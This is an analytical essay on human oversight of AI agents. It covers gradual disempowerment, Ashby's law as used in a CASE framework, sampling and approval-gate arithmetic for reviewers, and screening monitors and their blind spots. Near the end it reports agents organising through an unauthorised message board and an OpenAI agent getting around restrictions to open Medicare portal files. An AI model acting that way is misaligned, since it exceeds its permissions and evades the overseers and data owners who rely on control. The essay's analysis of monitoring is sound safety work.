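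If machines did most of the work, both kinds of influence would weaken. A strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with software. In Deutsch's terms, a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour can afford not to learn what they want. People might still grow richer while making a shrinking share of economic decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, machines would outcompete people for land and energy until people struggled to meet basic needs.

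Attempts to repair one institution can put more strain on another. For example, if the state taxes the profits from AI and pays everyone an income, people can keep buying what they need, but they then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. A company that grows rich from AI can also use its money to obtain laws that make it richer. This positive feedback makes gradual disempowerment more dangerous than most of the failures Chin and colleagues describe, because a population that has lost its influence may have no way to regain it.

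The argument depends on the claim that governments listen to their citizens because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues support this by pointing to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, since it has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs workers and taxes their wages. Norway therefore shows that good institutions can survive a windfall, but not that they would survive if the government no longer needed anyone to work.

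*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while employers still needed people for a third of all jobs, those people could still strike.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to eliminate oversight, because a company that has people check its machines will lose business to one that does not. Regulation can prevent this. Airlines compete fiercely, but they all put two pilots in the cockpit of a large passenger jet because regulators require it. But governments also compete, and each may fear that strict rules at home will help its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

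### The case against unaided review

They also doubt that people could supervise AI workers closely, because the work would be too fast, too extensive and too complex. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, base a similar claim on Ashby's law. They have run AI agents for a very large company, so they have practical experience but also an interest in the kind of system they recommend. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

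1. An overseer can keep agents within limits only if she has enough responses to match what they may do.
2. The variety of the agents' behaviour multiplies as a company adds agents, tools and freedom to act.
3. The variety of a human overseer is fixed.
4. Beyond a certain point, people without machine help must therefore fail, however good their managers are.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand, interrupt and override them. If Telukunta and colleagues are right, a company that only assigns someone to watch a screen will meet this requirement formally but not in practice.

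They express the first step as a formula, in which A is the agents' behaviour, O is the overseer's responses, and H measures variety in bits:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O)

This formula can't test whether an overseer is keeping up, because every overseer satisfies it, even one who is asleep. H(A | O) is the variety left in the agents' behaviour once the overseer's responses are known. The right-hand side is therefore the information that the responses carry about the behaviour, which can never exceed H(O). A sleeping overseer always gives the same response, none, so H(O) is zero and the two terms on the right cancel. Ashby's law would instead subtract the variety that the company can tolerate in the results. An overseer could fail that test, but how easily depends on how much the company can tolerate.

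The agents' variety grows quickly, though most of the differences between possible sequences of actions do not matter to anyone. An agent that uses five tools in a row, choosing each from ten, has 100,000 possible sequences, and with 20 tools to choose from it has 3.2 million. But an agent that reads the March invoices before the April ones usually gets the same result as one that reads April's first.

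The overseer also needs fewer responses than the argument suggests. An overseer who can only allow or refuse an action has one bit of response, but she can refuse a thousand different harmful actions and get the same harmless result each time. She struggles to notice which ones to refuse. Ashby's general, with his ten signallers, had the same problem. The case against unaided review is therefore much stronger if it rests on the overseer's limited attention rather than her limited responses.

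Interactions between agents take up more of the overseers' attention. With 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs that might affect each other, and with 200 there are 19,900. Telukunta and colleagues warn that a company that automates the release of new agents can add them faster than its overseers can keep track of these interactions. A reviewer who judges each action separately may also miss what agents do together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under test had organised themselves through a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Telukunta and colleagues suggest dividing agents into isolated groups. Splitting 200 agents into twenty groups of ten leaves only 900 pairs, provided that the agents do not find a way to communicate between groups.

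### What a reviewer can see

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions an hour, and 1 per cent of them are harmful. A reviewer has time to check 60, which she picks at random. The chance that all 60 are harmless is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, so she has about a 45 per cent chance of seeing any harmful action. On average, she misses more than 99 of the 100 harmful actions.

Working faster would not help the overseer much. She would need to check about 300 actions an hour for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful action, and she would still miss about 97 harmful ones.

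Random checks are much better at revealing that something is wrong in general. After eight hours, she has checked 480 actions and is 99 per cent likely to have found at least one harmful one. She can also estimate the share of harmful actions as about 1 per cent, give or take half a percentage point. A manager could use this to stop the agents and look for the fault, though about 800 harmful actions would already have happened. When harm is rarer, even this warning comes late:

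| Share of actions that are harmful | Harmful actions per hour | Chance of seeing at least one in an hour | Chance in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 45% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6% | 38% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.6% | 5% |

The company can accept these odds if the one harmful action in the last row is a misspelt name, but not if it is the deletion of every customer's records.

### Reviewing only what nobody can undo

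The company could instead let the agents work freely except for a few kinds of action that nobody can reverse, such as deleting backups, paying money into a new account or sending data outside the company. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 actions each hour are of these kinds, and ten of the 50 are harmful. The system holds all 50 until the reviewer approves or refuses them. She has time to check every one, with ten checks to spare. If she recognises 90% of the harmful actions, she stops nine an hour. With random checks, she would have seen one of these harmful actions about every 17 hours, and only after it had happened.

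The reviewer now looks at different things, and does so earlier, but she is no quicker than before. The other 90 harmful actions still go ahead, and someone has to notice and reverse them. In terms of Ashby's law, the company has accepted more variety in results that it can repair. An overseer therefore needs to match only the disturbances that matter. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd, who controls a flock without directing each sheep.

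Telukunta and colleagues also recommend requiring human approval only for actions with serious consequences and letting the agents' record determine how much freedom they have. A company that tolerates 50 bad decisions in 10,000 could give its agents more freedom while the count stays low and require more approvals as it approaches 50. This is negative feedback, and it works only if the company finds the bad decisions soon enough to count them.

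The company also has to draw up the right list. An agent might change an email address in a customer's file, which anyone can change back. That night, an ordinary billing program sends the customer's bank details to the new address. Nobody can undo that, but neither step was on the list.

The reviewer can also run out of time. If the company doubles its agents, 100 actions an hour will need approval. She can check only 60, so 320 will be waiting after eight hours. Her manager may then urge her to approve them more quickly. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. A reviewer with a stop button may hardly ever use it if she gets into trouble for every delay.

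### Does an overseer have to understand the machine?

Dyson (2019), a historian of technology, doubts in his *Possible Minds* essay *The Third Law* that any amount of supervision could be enough. He argues that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently. He adds that people can still build a machine they do not understand, so their ignorance will not protect them from it. He calls "provably 'good' AI" a myth and thinks people's relationship with true AI will always be a matter of faith.

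Samuel's checkers program is an awkward case for this law because it beat him even though he wrote it and knew how it chose its moves. Dyson could say that playing checkers is not intelligent behaviour, but then he would need to explain what is. He could also say that Samuel did not understand why one set of weights won more games than another. That is fair, but it defines understanding as following every decision, and people control many things without doing that, as when a bank puts a time lock on its vault without knowing what burglars are thinking.

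Dyson's conclusion about proof is also too sweeping. Engineers may be able to prove that a program cannot reach the network even if nobody can explain what it computes, although the proof will be worthless if they have overlooked a connection. People can also rely on test results and records of past errors, which are neither proof nor faith.

Dyson supports his claim with a version of Ashby's law that requires a controller to be as complex as the system it controls. Davies states the law the same way, but Ashby did not require this. Chin et al. and Telukunta et al. make a similar mistake with Conant and Ashby's theorem, which they cite to show that an overseer needs a good model of what she oversees. A consistent rule like the butler's would satisfy the theorem, though a model does help her when something new happens.

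Dyson is more persuasive when he describes control without a central controller. Drivers send their speed and position to an online map in exchange for traffic information, and the map then begins to direct where they go. A quiet side street can fill with cars even though no official decided to send them there. But the company that runs the map chose to have it recommend the fastest route, so residents know where to complain.

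### Helpers that need checking

Telukunta and colleagues do not want to abandon human oversight. They want machines to multiply what people can handle, and they express this in another formula:

human variety × G ≥ agents' variety

G is the factor by which machine help, such as programs that sort alerts or summarise agents' actions, increases the number of actions a reviewer can cover. A reviewer who can check 60 actions an hour needs a G of about 167 to cover all 10,000. She has to keep up at the busiest time, since an average hides the hours when she falls behind.

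Suppose the company adds a screening program that reads every action. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful actions and wrongly flags 99 (1 per cent) of the 9,900 harmless ones. The reviewer picks her 60 hourly checks from these 189 and finds about 29 harmful actions an hour, compared with 0.6 when she picked from all 10,000 actions.

But the program misses ten harmful actions an hour, and the reviewer will never find them if she checks only what it flags. If she spent 20 of her 60 hourly checks on unflagged actions, of which about one in 980 is harmful, she would find one harmful action every 49 hours, or about every six working days. The program therefore needs a regulator too. Telukunta and colleagues warn that "an ungoverned governor fails silently", and they want companies to measure how well their overseers and approval procedures work, including how long people take to respond to an alert.

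Testing the screening program is a smaller job than reviewing the agents, so it need not require an endless series of programs to check one another. Engineers could plant 100 known harmful actions and see how many the program flags. If it misses ten, they can estimate its miss rate at 10 per cent, give or take three percentage points, without waiting weeks for the reviewer to come across its mistakes. But the estimate covers only the kinds of harm they thought to plant.

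Running the screening program on the same AI model as the agents would also be unwise. If the model misclassifies a private file as public, the agents may send it out and the program may let them. Telukunta and colleagues therefore recommend different models for critical work. Wang and colleagues propose that agents also monitor their own reasoning, for example to detect when they keep repeating the same step. That could spare the reviewer some routine failures, but an agent that has misinterpreted its task may not detect any error in its reasoning.

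Machine help may also make the overseer worse at her job. Chin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant until the researchers took it away without warning. They then solved 57 per cent of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73 per cent. Solving fraction problems is very different from reviewing agents, so this is only weak evidence that a reviewer might lose the skill she needs to catch the program's mistakes. A company could guard against this by having her judge some actions before she sees whether the program flagged them.

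Even a good alert is useless until somebody acts on it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around restrictions and opened files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government's systems also failed to detect the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the access to 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing past activity.

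In those 54 days, the agents in the example above would have taken about 13 million actions. A screening program might have shortened this delay. But OpenAI then took another 29 days, until 10 September, to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agent's speed cannot explain this second delay, because people at the company already knew what had happened. For such cases, Telukunta and colleagues propose a version of Beer's algedonic signal, in which a serious alert goes straight to a responsible executive. In this case, the alert would also have had to reach the government whose files the agent had opened.
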